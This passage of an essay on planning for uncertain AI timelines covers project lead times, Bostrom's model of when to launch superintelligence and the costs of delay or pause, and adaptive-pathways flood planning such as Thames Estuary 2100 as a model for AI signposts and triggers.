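A project with a long lead time may already be close to its latest start date. Each year of delay lowers its chance of being in time by the probability that AI arrives in that year. By Kokotajlo's figures, that probability is about nine percentage points a year during the next presidential term, so delaying a project from January 2029 to January 2030 would cut its chance of being in time from 72% to about 63%.

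Ord's examples show how much a slow project can achieve. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord does not list the projects that failed or finished too late, so his examples are little evidence of how often a slow project succeeds.

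Preparing now can shorten the lead time of a later intervention. A government may be unwilling to pass a strict law on AI today, but its advisers can draft one. Suppose the law would take three years from scratch, but six months with a draft, evidence and supporters ready. With two years' warning, the government could pass it in time only if it had prepared. Ord expects the uncertainty about the deadline to last until events are already under way. If he is right, the most useful preparations are those that cut lead times to weeks.

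**Keeping options open.** Sometimes people can keep an option just by avoiding actions that would rule it out, as when the Dutch keep land free for wider dikes. People who warn about AI can preserve their credibility in the same way. If they name a year and nothing happens by then, the public may ignore them later, so Ord advises them to avoid statements that would discredit them if AI takes longer. He also advises against giving up one's principles to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or the government, since other people may be in charge by the time it matters.

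Pushing back the deadline by delaying advanced AI could help every other intervention, but it also has the largest downsides and the most ways to go wrong.

### The case for delay and its costs

How many interventions a delay adds depends on when it happens. By the central estimates above, if AI is two years away, one more year brings level 5 security and verification technology within reach. If AI is five years away, one more year adds none of the thirteen interventions, although people could use the time to improve the work they have already done.

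The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates what a delay would cost the people now alive in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below

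1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may be better than launching immediately if researchers are making AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and λ measures how fast the risk is falling. At that point, another year of safety work would save as many expected years of life as the year's ordinary deaths would cost.

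| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the delays are short, either because safety work is so slow that waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, or because it is fast enough to be finished soon.

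Bostrom also expects a pause to achieve the most at the end, when researchers can test the finished system and use it to help with the work. He advises moving quickly until the system is built and slowly after that, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year for five years while developers build the system. Once they have it, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause after the system is ready is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, and about nine months if it starts at 20%.

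These results depend heavily on whose interests count. The paper considers only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future would wait much longer. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and all other dangers together have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. The chance of surviving everything is highest after a delay of about 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table. The 29-year figure assumes safety work keeps up its pace for three decades, which is doubtful, but even at a much slower pace the two delays would still be far apart.

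Nobody can simply choose a launch date, however, and an attempt at delay may do harm. Bostrom considers three forms that it could take:

- The leading company could use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new law and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but today's leads are only a few months long.
- A government could impose a moratorium. This could last longer, but an exemption for national security might move the work into military projects with less outside scrutiny.
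- Several countries could agree to stop. If the agreement covered every country, the work could not simply move elsewhere, but enforcing it might require a dangerously powerful authority, and the ban might never end.

Bostrom adds that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help more. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may also advance suddenly once the pause ends. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of this is, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. He also acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause might still bring more money to safety research.

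Measures to delay the deadline also take time to prepare. A treaty with working inspections might take ten years, so one started from scratch could not extend a two-year horizon. Bostrom suggests a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Even that would require inspectors and procedures that both sides accepted, and people could start preparing those now.

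When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best launch date depends on the results instead of being fixed in advance. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so the tests are useful only if developers are willing to act on them. In one scenario, this plan shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%.

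### Plans that respond to signs

Flood planners have used a similar approach for more than a decade. An adaptive pathways plan sets out what to do now, which measures could follow, and what would make planners move from one to the next. A *signpost* is something they measure, such as the sea level. A *trigger* is the value at which they start work on the next measure, and it has to leave enough time to finish:

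trigger = level at which the present defence fails − yearly change × lead time.

Suppose a sea wall can cope with a rise of 60 centimetres, the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, and a replacement takes twenty years. The trigger for starting work is then a rise of 40 centimetres. If the sea rises by two centimetres a year, the trigger is 20 centimetres. So planners have to watch how fast the sea is rising as well as how far it has risen, and move the trigger when the speed changes.

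London's defences against flooding from the Thames follow such a plan. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full review of the plan, which dates from 2012. The agency, which is responsible for the plan, moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, because whatever replaces or improves the barrier has to be working by 2070.

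Some of the change came from better estimates of lead times. The upgrades downstream of the barrier are due by 2040. The agency had allowed five years to plan them and now allows ten to fifteen. Planning therefore has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, and earlier still to leave time for construction.

The review also justified having kept several options open. In 2012 the best two appeared to be upgrading the existing barrier and building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, all of which remain available until the decision. It also explains that higher defences upstream would let the agency close the barrier less often, leaving more time for the maintenance that keeps it reliable.

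According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check the signposts every five years and update the plan every ten. The signposts include the sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people and homes at risk. This schedule may be frequent enough for the sea, but it would be far too slow for AI, where one forecaster's median forecast moved by more than a year in three months.

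### What ten years of use have shown

Planners have drawn up adaptive pathways more often than they have carried them out. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant et al., 2024) examined 238 papers. Of these, 167 contained a case study, but only 18 identified signposts and only 13 went on to set triggers. Few plans had been fully implemented. Haasnoot helped invent the method, which makes the admission more convincing.

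The reasons were mostly political and legal. Existing planning rules expect a fixed plan. Officials are reluctant to leave developers unsure of what they will be allowed to build, and developers want to profit before any restrictions take effect. American courts have rejected some adaptive water plans because the agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties.

Haasnoot and colleagues still found that the method helps people notice options and see which decisions would rule them out. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, officials and residents worried less when they saw they did not have to do everything at once. But flexibility depends on future governments keeping their promises. Along the Hutt River in New Zealand, residents asked for houses to be removed immediately to make room for the river, because the money was available then and might not be later.

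New Zealand has used the method for about ten years. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025) reports that the country has made progress in designing signals and triggers, but that taking practical action before the damage occurs is still hard. A trigger is no use if the people who set it can ignore it. The Dutch programme is harder to ignore because it has long-term funding, a basis in law and a review every six years.

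AI has possible signposts too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses the speedup that AI gives to programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that they worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the part of the speedup above 1 was doubling every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when the speedup reached about 20. On those figures, that was 21 months away. An intervention that takes L months and has to be ready by then must start when the speedup reaches

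1 + 19/2^(L/5).

The trigger for a one-year project is therefore a speedup of about 4.6. For a two-year project it is about 1.7, which the speedup had already passed.

Unlike the sea level, this signpost is very hard to read. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, their average estimate of the speedup was 4x. METR measured 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought its method underestimated the speedup. Coding was 13 months from being automated if the true figure was 4x, and nearly three years away if it was 1.2x. A company that waited for agreement on the measurement might miss the trigger, so it makes sense to choose several signposts and decide in advance what to do when they conflict.

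### When early work has the wrong target

Starting early achieves little if the work addresses the wrong problem. Waiting may make it more likely to address the right one, but also more likely to be late. On Kokotajlo's figures, a project that could finish by January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, and delaying it by one presidential term reduces this to 37%. The delay is worthwhile only if it makes the project at least 1.9 times as likely to address the right problem. On Ord's forecast, finishing in 2038 instead of five years from now cuts the chance of being in time from 80% to 50%, so a factor of 1.6 is enough.

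In 2014 Ord guessed that, for a danger 25 to 35 years away, research done closer to the time might be more than ten times as valuable as research done in 2014, which would easily justify waiting. But if AI arrives in 2028, the systems will probably resemble today's, and a tool for monitoring today's models has a good chance of being useful. If it arrives in 2045, that tool will probably be obsolete, but money, trained researchers and trusted institutions could still help.

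So specific work makes most sense as preparation for an early date, and general work for a late one. In the Forethought essay, Ord similarly suggests that people planning for later dates should rely less on the details of today's companies and politics, spend less time on daily AI news, and take more seriously ideas that would not work now.

When a slow project has to be specific, such as a device for verifying a treaty, planners can begin with the parts that several designs would share. Suppose two designs are equally likely to be the right one, each takes four years, and the first three years of work are the same for both. Engineers can start now and choose between the designs three years later. If they wait three years to learn which design is right before starting, they finish in year seven instead of year four, and their choice is no better informed.
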